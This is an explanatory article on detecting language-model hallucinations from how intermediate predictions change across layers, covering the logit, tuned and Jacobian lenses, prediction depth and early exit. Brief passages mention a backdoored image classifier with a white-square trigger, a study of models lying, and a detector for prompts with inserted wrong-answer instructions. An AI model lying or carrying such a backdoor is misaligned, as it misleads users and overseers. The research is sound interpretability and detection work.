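# Detecting hallucinations from how a language model's predictions change across its layers

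## How a language model builds a prediction layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of similarly built layers that develop each prediction step by step. Some of the resulting answers are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. The wording rarely reveals them, because the model produces an invented date as fluently as a real one. One family of detectors looks for hallucinations in the intermediate predictions that form across the layers before each word is produced. Researchers hope that these predictions settle early when the model has learned an answer well, and fluctuate when the answer is fabricated.

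Detectors of this kind take little compute. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriLens* that methods based on internal values need only a single run of the model, with no repeated sampling and no outside reference to check against. But they require access to those values, and a company's interface shows little besides the model's text, so the experiments use models with published weights.

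### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B-chat, which Meta released in 2023, makes a convenient specimen, since Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used it for an early study of false answers across layers. It has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 32 layers, and it represents each token of the input as a vector of 4,096 numbers. An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector, h_0. Every layer then updates it by addition:

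h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position after layer l. a_l is the output of the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other positions as a weighted average. m_l is the output of the layer's feed-forward module, which works on one position at a time. Yang and colleagues build on earlier research that treats the feed-forward module as a memory from which the network retrieves facts. Both modules receive a normalised copy of the vector (rescaled to a standard size). The feed-forward module comes second, so its input already includes a_l.

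Each module adds its output to the hidden state, so after any layer the hidden state equals the starting embedding plus everything the modules have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel that carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Whatever layer 5 adds stays in the sum until a later module adds a vector that cancels it. The paper studies toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward modules, but large transformers have the same additive structure.

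After the final layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, to get one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A ten-token answer from Llama 2 7B therefore involves ten passes and 320 hidden states at the positions that predict those tokens, and a detector has to reduce all of this to one risk score.

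Some recent models do not use the simple sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for that series, gives the update as X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l), where the state X holds several parallel streams and learned matrices mix them (B_l), feed them into each module F_l (A_l) and distribute its output (C_l). DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers and four such streams, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), and *GHC* (2026) mentions several other recent language models that use a simplified variant. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. A detection method that decodes intermediate states therefore needs a way to merge the streams first, and results from single-stream models such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma may not hold for the merged state.

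### Decoding a state before the last layer

The output matrix normally does its work once, after the final layer. Every earlier hidden state has the same number of coordinates, however, so the same step can run on any of them:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

Norm is the model's own final normalisation, and p_l is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. This method, called the logit lens, dates from 2020, when a pseudonymous researcher applied it to GPT-2 and found that the decoded distributions moved more or less steadily towards the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the sequence p_1, p_2, …, p_L at one position the prediction trajectory. The hidden-state trajectory is the sequence of undecoded vectors, h_1 to h_L.

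A transformer's intermediate states can be decoded because each layer adds its update to the hidden state. Equal vector size would not be enough, since a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its output would be the same, but its intermediate states would decode to gibberish. In a transformer, the final hidden state equals h_l plus the sum of all updates from the layers after l. Belrose and colleagues show that the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero, which gives the output the model would have without the remaining layers. If those layers contribute little, or mostly strengthen the leading token, p_l will resemble the final distribution, but it may not if they contribute a lot.

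p_l may therefore not reflect what the network is computing at layer l. The lens shows what is present in a state, and *PatchLens* (2026) warns that this may differ both from the eventual output and from the information that later layers use. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that in small 12-layer models, much of the intermediate content lies in directions that have little effect on the scores the output matrix produces. The lens also introduces distortions, and the tuned lens corrects some of them with a trained map for each layer.

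In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied how predictions change across layers by feeding the beginnings of Wikipedia passages to four open models and decoding every layer with the tuned lens. In one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of the first layer's top-ranked tokens were no longer ranked first at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers have gathered little context, so general word frequency is the best available basis for a prediction.

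It is normal for the leading token to change between layers, and a detector that treated every change as a warning would flag most of what a model writes. If instability signals hallucination at all, it must be instability of a particular kind, or at a particular depth or token. Gupta and colleagues found that when the answer to a factual question spans several tokens, the first emerges in much later layers than the second and third. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a matching pattern in the output of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, where uncertainty peaks at the first answer token and drops sharply afterwards. Much of the choice between a right and a wrong answer seems to happen at the first token.

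### Missing knowledge and failed retrieval

From here on, a hallucination means a fluent answer that is false or that the given context does not support. Experiments need a more mechanical rule, and they use different ones. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer as a hallucination. Jiang and colleagues check whether the correct answer appears in the first ten tokens of the output, so evasive replies ("not clear from the provided biographical information", in one of their examples) count as hallucinations along with false names. A detector trained under this rule may partly learn to recognise evasion.

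False answers also have at least two sources. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to produce it under this particular wording. Simhi and colleagues separated the two for each model. They first tested whether the model consistently gave the correct answer when asked directly, and then whether other harmless prompts still led it to a wrong answer. To check that the split reflects something inside the network, they tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards correct answers. Steering cut hallucinations by up to 22% where the model had the knowledge and by less than 8% where it didn't, as one would expect if only the cases with stored knowledge had something to recover.

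Failed retrieval is common even in very large models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the original text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts by this test, but without first generating intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of them across differently worded questions. Developers are likely to prioritise Wikipedia in training, so the share of missing knowledge is presumably higher for more obscure material. It is also higher in smaller models. The open models of seven to nine billion parameters that Yang and colleagues and Simhi and colleagues used probably make some errors because they lack the knowledge and others because they fail to retrieve it.

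Sok and colleagues supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this repaired between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The supplied token reveals part of the answer, so a repaired error does not by itself prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore ran further tests and found that the models could also answer most of the repaired questions correctly when they reasoned first.

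Hallucinations caused by failed retrieval could produce quite different patterns across layers from those caused by missing knowledge. If retrieval fails, the correct token may rise in the ranking in some middle layer and then be overtaken by another token. If the model lacks the knowledge, it has no basis for ranking the correct token highly, and its predictions might change little, shift between candidates, or converge smoothly on something plausible. A single pattern is therefore unlikely to fit all hallucinations.

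### Two paths to the same output

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a model has four layers and a vocabulary of just three tokens, A, B and C. At the first token of an answer, the logit lens gives these probabilities in two different cases:

| Layer | Steady case (A, B, C) | Late-change case (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 |
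| 3 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 |
| 4 (output) | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |

In the steady case, A leads from the start and its lead grows. In the late-change case, B leads by a growing margin for three layers, and then the last layer raises A from 0.25 to 0.90. A user would see the same answer in both cases.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen token, 0.90 in both cases. Another is the entropy of the distribution,

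H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. Here the maximum is ln 3, about 1.10, and the output entropy is 0.39 in both cases. No other function of the final distribution could separate them either.

Telling the cases apart takes a comparison between layers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

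KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero when the two agree, has no upper limit, and depends on which of them serves as the reference. Between the output and layer 3 of the late-change case it is 0.96 in one direction and 1.26 in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes this awkwardness by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

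The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and ranges from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69. Between layer 3 and the output, it is 0.01 in the steady case and 0.24 in the late-change case, so a detector that used it as a risk score would rate the late-change answer as much riskier.

Such a ranking is usually judged by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes datasets easier to compare but also means that a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms where errors are rare. Output confidence alone is already a competitive baseline. In the 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, the entropy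 of the output distribution at the first answer token predicted errors with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85.

A second competing method, the single-layer probe, uses the internal states but ignores how they change from layer to layer. It is a classifier trained on the hidden state of one layer to predict whether an answer is correct. The simplest version computes a weighted sum, w·h_l + b, and converts it into a probability, with the weights w and the offset b fitted to answers already labelled right or wrong. The logit lens needs no labels, but it reduces a hidden state to scores for possible next tokens, while a probe can use any direction in the vector that is correlated with error, including directions unrelated to the next token.

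The table doesn't show whether A is true. The last layer could have retrieved the stored fact, replacing a common word that had ranked first only because it is frequent. B could just as well be the correct answer, overridden by the last layer, as in some trajectories Jiang and colleagues observed, where the correct token gained probability in the middle of the network and later layers suppressed it. A steady prediction isn't necessarily safer, since a model that has absorbed a popular misconception might produce it with little change across layers. The question is therefore whether, among answers with the same output distribution, those whose predictions changed more across layers are wrong more often.

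## Decoding intermediate layers and the errors this introduces

A prediction trajectory depends on the decoder as well as the model, and a poor decoder can show a late change where nothing unusual happened. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its state before the last layer gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The last layer then adds 3 to A's score, as it does for every input. The logit lens leaves out this constant, so it gives B a probability of 0.73 before the last layer, while the final output gives A 0.88. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is 0.21, close to the 0.24 of the late-change case above. A decoder that includes the constant gives A 0.88 before the last layer too.

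A trained decoder can also hide a real change. If the last layer raises A only for some inputs, and the earlier state contains information about which ones, the decoder can learn to use that information and rank A first before the model does. The tuned lens is prone to this error, while the logit lens is prone to adding spurious changes.

### Faults of the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens over others in GPT-Neo-2.7B. At each layer, they averaged the lens's distributions over many text positions and compared the result with the average of the model's actual output distributions. If the lens were unbiased, each token's average probability would be the same in both. The KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the divergence between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models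 that differ in size by a factor of 75, is only 0.0068 bits.

The distortion varies from token to token, which is a problem for a detector. If the lens assigns too little probability to the first token of certain names until the last layer, their probability will rise late whether they are right or wrong. If those names are also more common among wrong answers, the detector will get a good AUROC for a reason unrelated to instability.

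The logit lens barely works in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers. After "The capital of France is", the lens might rank "is" first through most of the network. The trajectory would then contain a large jump where another token replaces "is", even if much earlier layers already strongly favored "Paris". In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

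Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two properties of the hidden states. The updates that the lens omits may be far from zero on average, so the output matrix may receive a vector unlike its usual inputs. The coordinates also drift, with the patterns of variation in the hidden states becoming less similar the further apart two layers are. A few coordinates make this worse because their variance is extreme at some layers but not at others.

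The choice of lens can reverse a finding about early layers. When Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, frequent words dominated the first layers. When they used the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens at the same depth were outside the thousand most frequent. They attribute this to failed decoding, since the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens and a more or less arbitrary pick will usually be one of them.

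### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens inserts one trained map per layer before the usual decoding step:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The vector b_l stands in for the average of the omitted updates, and the matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues started each A_l as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. They then ran the model on ordinary text and, keeping the model itself fixed, adjusted A_l and b_l to reduce the average of KL(p_L‖p_l), where p_L is the model's output distribution. The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, so training needs no labelled answers and does not reward the map for learning facts that the model lacks.

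For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, each map has about 17 million weights, so 32 maps have a little over half a billion. Belrose and colleagues needed only 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, and training a full set took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. A lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of the same model. On conversations with the chat model Vicuna 13B, a lens trained on the underlying LLaMA 13B did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

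Across the models tested, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity (a measure of how improbable the actual next token is under the decoded distribution). *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the accuracy of the two lenses in a 12-layer model. At the sixth layer, the top-ranked token was correct 8.6% of the time with the logit lens and 16.2% with the tuned lens. At the ninth layer, the figures were 22.7% and 29.7%, and at the last layer both were 39.0%.

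The tuned lens doesn't improve on the logit lens for every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image tokens of four vision-language models and counted how many decoded tokens were interpretable. The tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens in one model and worse in the other three.

### Whether the trained map runs ahead of the model

A map trained to match the final output can use any pattern in h_l that correlates with that output, including information the model has not yet used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, provides some direct evidence that this happens. It found that when a task requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of that step. The study describes the tuned lens as less useful than the plain logit lens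 for inspecting internal computation.

The Jacobian lens is an alternative that replaces the trained map with a measured one. For each layer, it measures how a small change in h_l alters the final hidden states at the same and later positions, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix, J_l, replaces A_l. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the method reduces to the logit lens when J_l is set to the identity. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the Jacobian lens decoded "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

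Belrose and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection and tested whether the model relies on the same features as the lens. They searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. On Pythia 160M, they also replaced the most influential part of the state with the corresponding part from another input. The lens's prediction and the model's output tended to shift similarly, somewhat more so with the tuned lens than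 with the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens does not rely on patterns the model ignores. It is weaker evidence about timing, which matters most for a trajectory. The test measures the effect on the output after the remaining layers have run, so a direction that is present at layer 18 but first used at layer 22 would pass, even though the lens could show the result four layers too early.

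Gupta and colleagues checked the timing more directly. They inserted the hidden state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. As they moved the insertion from early to late layers, the model's answer switched from one of the option letters to "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where near-misses such as "neutral" and lower-case letters kept the exact options out of the top ranks until much later layers.

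The logit lens and the tuned lens can miss the same information. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering made models carry out simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in 14 cases where the logit lens could not decode the answers. The tuned lens also failed in 13 of these cases. That version could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so one with a full matrix might have decoded more. A flat trajectory may therefore mean either that nothing relevant is changing or that the decoder misses the directions in which relevant changes occur.

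### Normalisation and separate modules

Omitting the final normalisation can change a detector's results. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models divide the state vector by its root-mean-square size and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the logit-lens formula without this step. Longer vectors then produce more extreme scores, so entropy partly measures vector length. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83. Doubling the vector changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the entropy falls to 0.44 although the ranking is the same. With normalisation, doubling the vector leaves both the scores and the entropy unchanged.

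*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) decodes the state at two points within a layer, before the attention module and before the feed-forward module, using the normalisation that belongs to each point. Each normalisation has its own learned weights, so the results are not interchangeable with those from the final normalisation.

Decoding the attention output a_l or the feed-forward output m_l separately, as Yang and colleagues do in TriLens, can also exaggerate its effect on the prediction. Inside the model, a_l's contribution to the scores is divided by r(h_l), the size of the whole state, but the lens divides a_l by its own size, r(a_l). If a_l is a tenth as large as the state, the lens magnifies its scores tenfold, so an update that barely affects the prediction can produce a confident-looking distribution. Yang and colleagues accept that these decoded distributions are not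 next-token predictions and use them only as features that may correlate with error. Dividing by r(h_l) instead would measure each module's actual contribution, and the contributions would add up to the scores of the whole state.

### Which tokens to read

Jiang and colleagues read the state at the last token of the prompt, which predicts the first answer token. In a chat model, this position usually follows several formatting tokens, and reading the state at one of those instead can be misleading. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that at such tokens the logit lens showed candidate answers in the intermediate and late layers, then switched to the next formatting token only at the last layer. This happened when the model was lying and also at many tokens when it was telling the truth, so a detector that looks for late changes would flag both.

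Averaging over the whole answer avoids relying on one position, but it makes the result depend on wording. Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. A wordy answer will therefore look steadier than a bare name. The answer's length also affects the average. Among correct answers from Pythia-6.9B, a one-token fact emerged around layer 15, while the tokens of a three-token fact emerged around layers 27, 20 and 12, which averages to almost 20.

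For wrong answers, a detector must also determine where the answer ends. If the correct answer is "Washington D.C." and the model says "New York and it is awesome", averaging over five tokens, the length of the reference answer, would include text that follows the false answer. Gupta and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5, to mark where the false answer ended. A detector that takes its span from the reference answer relies on information that would be unavailable in actual use, and it may end up distinguishing answers from the text that follows them rather than correct answers from wrong ones.

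Multiple-choice questions avoid the issue because the answer is a single letter. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) computes the softmax over the answer letters only, which makes trajectories easier to compare but removes competition from all other tokens. With two answer options, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 in the full vocabulary become 0.67 and 0.33, as if the model had already narrowed its choice to those two letters.

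### Evidence from newer models

Most published studies validating these decoding methods use small models with a conventional design. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing logit-lens software is practical only for models below roughly 10 billion parameters. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, extended the logit lens to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 but did not measure how faithful the decoded predictions are.

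The Claude study, the main exception, found that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge earlier, and that even the Jacobian lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the network. It also found that the top prediction can switch late in ordinary output. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top prediction over a range of layers, and the final layers then switched to the next piece of the word it was copying.

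Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward modules called experts, have had less scrutiny. *MoE Lens* (2026) applies the logit lens to them and describes the decoded predictions as converging roughly towards the output. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that the probability of the correct token rose at every step, but in a deliberately undertrained model of 36 million parameters. Neither result shows that a lens is reliable in a large mixture-of-experts model. A tuned lens might do worse in these models, because it uses one map per layer for tokens that passed through different experts.

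Reasoning adds another difficulty because a model may settle on an answer many tokens before stating it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used the tuned lens to look for an intermediate fact while models reasoned in writing. It counted the fact as present if its first token ranked in the top 100 at any layer, at either of two positions. This criterion may be adequate for detecting a trace of the fact, but it is far too loose to identify the layer where a prediction changes.

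### Checks for a trajectory detector

The most informative check is to run the same detector with both lenses. Belrose and colleagues did this for a detector that flagged prompts with an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer. On one set of yes/no questions, its AUROC was 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. On a set of difficult science questions, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.80, respectively. Jiang and colleagues' results give particular reason to check hallucination detectors, because the two lenses gave opposite readings of when a false answer emerges. Some findings hold with either lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares the inner workings of different models, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses and found that the change had no significant effect, though with a single training run. Agreement between the lenses does not prove that a finding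 is correct, because both use the same output matrix and can miss the same information.

A detector should also stay accurate when tested only on right and wrong answers that begin with the same token, or at least with tokens of similar frequency, since this removes much of the advantage it could get from token bias. It should still work without the early layers, where decoding is least reliable. If it doesn't, the signal from all layers may still predict errors, but it would be hard to interpret as a change in the model's prediction.

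The test prompts should differ from those used to train the lens or any classifier that uses its output. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from between 0.77 and 0.83 with its original prompt to between 0.16 and 0.73 with a prompt adapted to the task. Padding of the same length, with no useful content, also lowered its performance.

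## Early exit and prediction depth as earlier uses of the same signal

Before researchers looked for hallucinations in prediction trajectories, they used the layer at which a prediction settles to measure how difficult an input was for a network. They also saved computation by skipping the remaining layers once the prediction seemed settled, which is known as early exit. Much of this work used image classifiers, whose errors are easy to count because every image has a known correct class.

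### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, gave the settling point a precise definition. To decode a layer, they found the 30 training images whose vectors at that layer lay closest to the vector of the image in question, and took the most common class among them. If c_l is the class decoded after layer l, and c_final is the network's output, then

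prediction depth = min { l : c_k = c_final for every k ≥ l }

Suppose layers 1 to 4 decode to cat, dog, cat, cat, and the network outputs "cat". The prediction depth is 3 because every layer from there on matches the output. Layer 1 also matches, but layer 2 does not. The calculation doesn't use the image's correct class, so the depth is just as easy to compute for an unlabelled image.

The choice of decoder mattered here too. In one network, a trained linear classifier could already separate all the training images by class after the first convolutional step, so nearly every training image would have looked settled at that point. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, predictions settled more gradually across the layers.

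Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four datasets, holding out a random tenth of the images each time. Average prediction depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, higher for house numbers, and highest for a set of photographs with 100 classes, which roughly matches how a person would rank the tasks by difficulty. An image's prediction depth was similar across random seeds and correlated across architectures. The correlation was stronger between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a plain one.

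Images whose predictions settled in earlier layers were more likely to be classified correctly, and the networks had usually learned them earlier in training. These images also had larger output margins (the gap between the two highest scores). In one architecture, the correlation between prediction depth and the logarithm of this margin was −0.70. Much of a depth-based detector's success could therefore come from information already in the output, or from the difficulty of the question.

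Prediction depth was more closely related to agreement between networks than to correctness. For each image, Baldock and colleagues found the class that most networks chose when they had not been trained on that image, and counted how many networks chose it. Images with a lower average depth had a higher minimum level of agreement, whether or not the majority was right. Depth in a single network also predicted the agreement among 24 others. When the depth was low and the majority was wrong, many networks gave the same wrong class.

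Many of these images were mislabelled or looked like something else. For example, the networks classified birds flying against a blue sky as aeroplanes. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, found similar cases in a network with about 90% accuracy. The network classified a truck without a cabin as a ship, and the prediction settled very early, although human annotators had little trouble with the image.

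For other errors, the network's prediction settled late. Baldock and colleagues picked out 100 images that had a high prediction depth when held out of training and a low one when included. The full network classified only 25% of these correctly, while the nearest-neighbour decoder at layer 4 got 98% right. But the selection relied on each image's depth after the network had trained on its label, so the same rule can't be used on a new image.

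### Correct predictions that later layers overturn

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras had already studied such reversals in *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018). They attached six small classifiers to each of four image networks, at points between about 15% and 90% of the way through the network's computation. In one version, they trained only the added classifiers and froze the original network, so its outputs stayed the same.

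One of these networks classified 59% of a 200-class test set correctly. For another 16% of the images, about two-fifths of the network's errors, the output was wrong but at least one internal classifier had given the correct class. That share of errors reached 50% in other settings. The count is generous, since one correct guess among six is enough, and without the label there is no way to know which guess to trust. The correct predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

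Kaya and colleagues studied one case where the cause of the reversal was known. Their network had a backdoor, meaning that someone had trained it to output "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time. Accuracy then fell to 76%, then 38%, and finally 12% at the output. Stopping the network at the first sufficiently confident internal prediction brought accuracy back to 84%. A late change in prediction can therefore be a sign of error, at least when the cause of the error acts late in the network.

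Kaya and colleagues turned the disagreement between layers into an error signal, which they called confusion:

confusion(x) = Σ_i ‖p_final − p_i‖₁

Here p_i is the distribution from internal classifier i, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For the two invented trajectories in the first section, confusion is 1.80 in the steady case and 3.60 in the late-change case. This measure is essentially already a divergence-based hallucination detector, though for images and with trained decoders.

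On the 200-class task, after rescaling by the mean and standard deviation on the training images, confusion averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. The output's confidence averaged 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones, a smaller gap relative to its spread. Only 5.5% of errors had less confusion than the average correct prediction, while 24% had more confidence. Confusion therefore misses fewer errors when each score's average for correct predictions is the cut-off. However, the two cut-offs may wrongly flag different numbers of correct predictions, so this comparison cannot replace an AUROC.

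### Early exit in language models

A language model can exit early at every token, which saves more computation, but a bad exit can affect every later token. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built such a system on T5, which uses one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. After each of the eight layers in the output stack, the system computed a confidence score and produced the token immediately if the score reached a threshold λ.

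Schuster and colleagues compared three scores. The softmax gap is the difference between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer. Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the current layer's hidden state and the previous layer's, which assumes that the prediction has settled once the hidden state stops changing. The learned score comes from a linear classifier trained to predict from the hidden state whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's.

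To choose λ, they started with a strict threshold and lowered it in steps. At each step they measured Ê, the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text over n calibration prompts, and tested whether the true average could still exceed a tolerance δ. A simple version of the test uses

p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²) for Ê < δ

and accepts the threshold if p is at most 0.05. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.04 gives p = 0.03 and passes, while 0.05 gives p = 0.08 and fails. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The resulting guarantee holds with 95% confidence, but it concerns the average over prompts, so individual outputs may still differ a lot.

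At this tolerance, the system used the following average number of layers per token:

| Exit score | Summarisation | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gap | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Learned classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |

The softmax gap needed the fewest layers on every task. Hidden-state saturation saved almost no layers in summarisation and translation, so how much the hidden state changed between layers was a poor guide to whether the prediction had settled. An idealised rule that exited at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's needed only 1.5 layers per token in summarisation, with almost no loss of quality, so there was still a lot of room for improvement.

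These low numbers depend on training. Schuster and colleagues trained every decoder layer to predict the next token, whereas ordinary training does this only for the final layer. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, at the last token of 5,000 prompts that called for a decision. The decoded token matched the final one in 6% of cases at layer 28, 32% at layer 32 and 78% at layer 35, so the last layer changed the top token in more than a fifth of cases. Some of these changes may come from distortions of the logit lens, but if a detector used the logit lens on this model, its results would still include them.

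### Difficulty and unusual prompts in the tuned-lens study

Belrose and colleagues applied prediction depth to ordinary language models, using the tuned lens as the decoder. To test whether depth measures difficulty, they compared it with the order in which Pythia 12B learned its answers. The model is available at 143 stages of its training, so for each multiple-choice question they could find the stage after which its answer no longer changed. If depth measures difficulty, answers that the model learned late in training should also settle in late layers.

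With the tuned lens, they found a positive rank correlation on all 11 tasks for which they report results, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two. On a task about duplicate questions, it was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens, so questions that settled late appeared to be learned early when measured with the logit lens and late when measured with the tuned lens.

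Both measurements use the model's own final answer as the reference point, and that answer may have little to do with the truth. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options, the model got 21.4% right, no better than guessing, yet the correlation between depth and learning time was still 0.50. Some answers settled early both in training and in the network, but most of these were wrong.

In the same study, Belrose and colleagues built the detector of inserted instructions described in the previous section. They recorded the log probability of every answer option at each layer (or, with two options, the difference between them) and joined these values into one vector per prompt. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors using only prompts without inserted instructions.

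The better detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five of nine tasks. But a baseline that measured only how far the middle layer's hidden state lay from its usual distribution on normal prompts did equally well or better on eight. On a task about the timing and duration of events, the baseline scored 1.00 and the trajectories 0.74. The trajectories did better only on the harder science questions, where they scored 0.81 and the baseline 0.57. Belrose and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might work better, since the baseline uses many dimensions from a single layer and the trajectories use a few numbers from every layer.

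Success at this task also doesn't imply success at detecting hallucinations. On one set of yes/no questions where the AUROC was 1.00, the model answered only 67% of the normal prompts correctly. The experiment counted the other third, which were ordinary errors, as normal, so a perfect score required the detector to rate them as less anomalous than the prompts with the inserted instruction.

### Agreement with the full model and agreement with the facts

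Early exit aims to reproduce the full model's output with less computation, so repeating the full model's false answer counts as a success. The accuracy of the two versions can differ by at most the share of questions on which they disagree. For example, if the full model is right on 60% of questions and early exit matches its answers on 99% of all questions, early exit is right on between 59% and 61%.

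Many exit rules use this standard in training and calibration. Schuster and colleagues train their classifier against the last layer's top token. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) likewise records whether the shallow and full predictions match, and sets its threshold by the estimated probability of a match. Both rules would therefore allow an early exit on a popular misconception if the prediction settled early.

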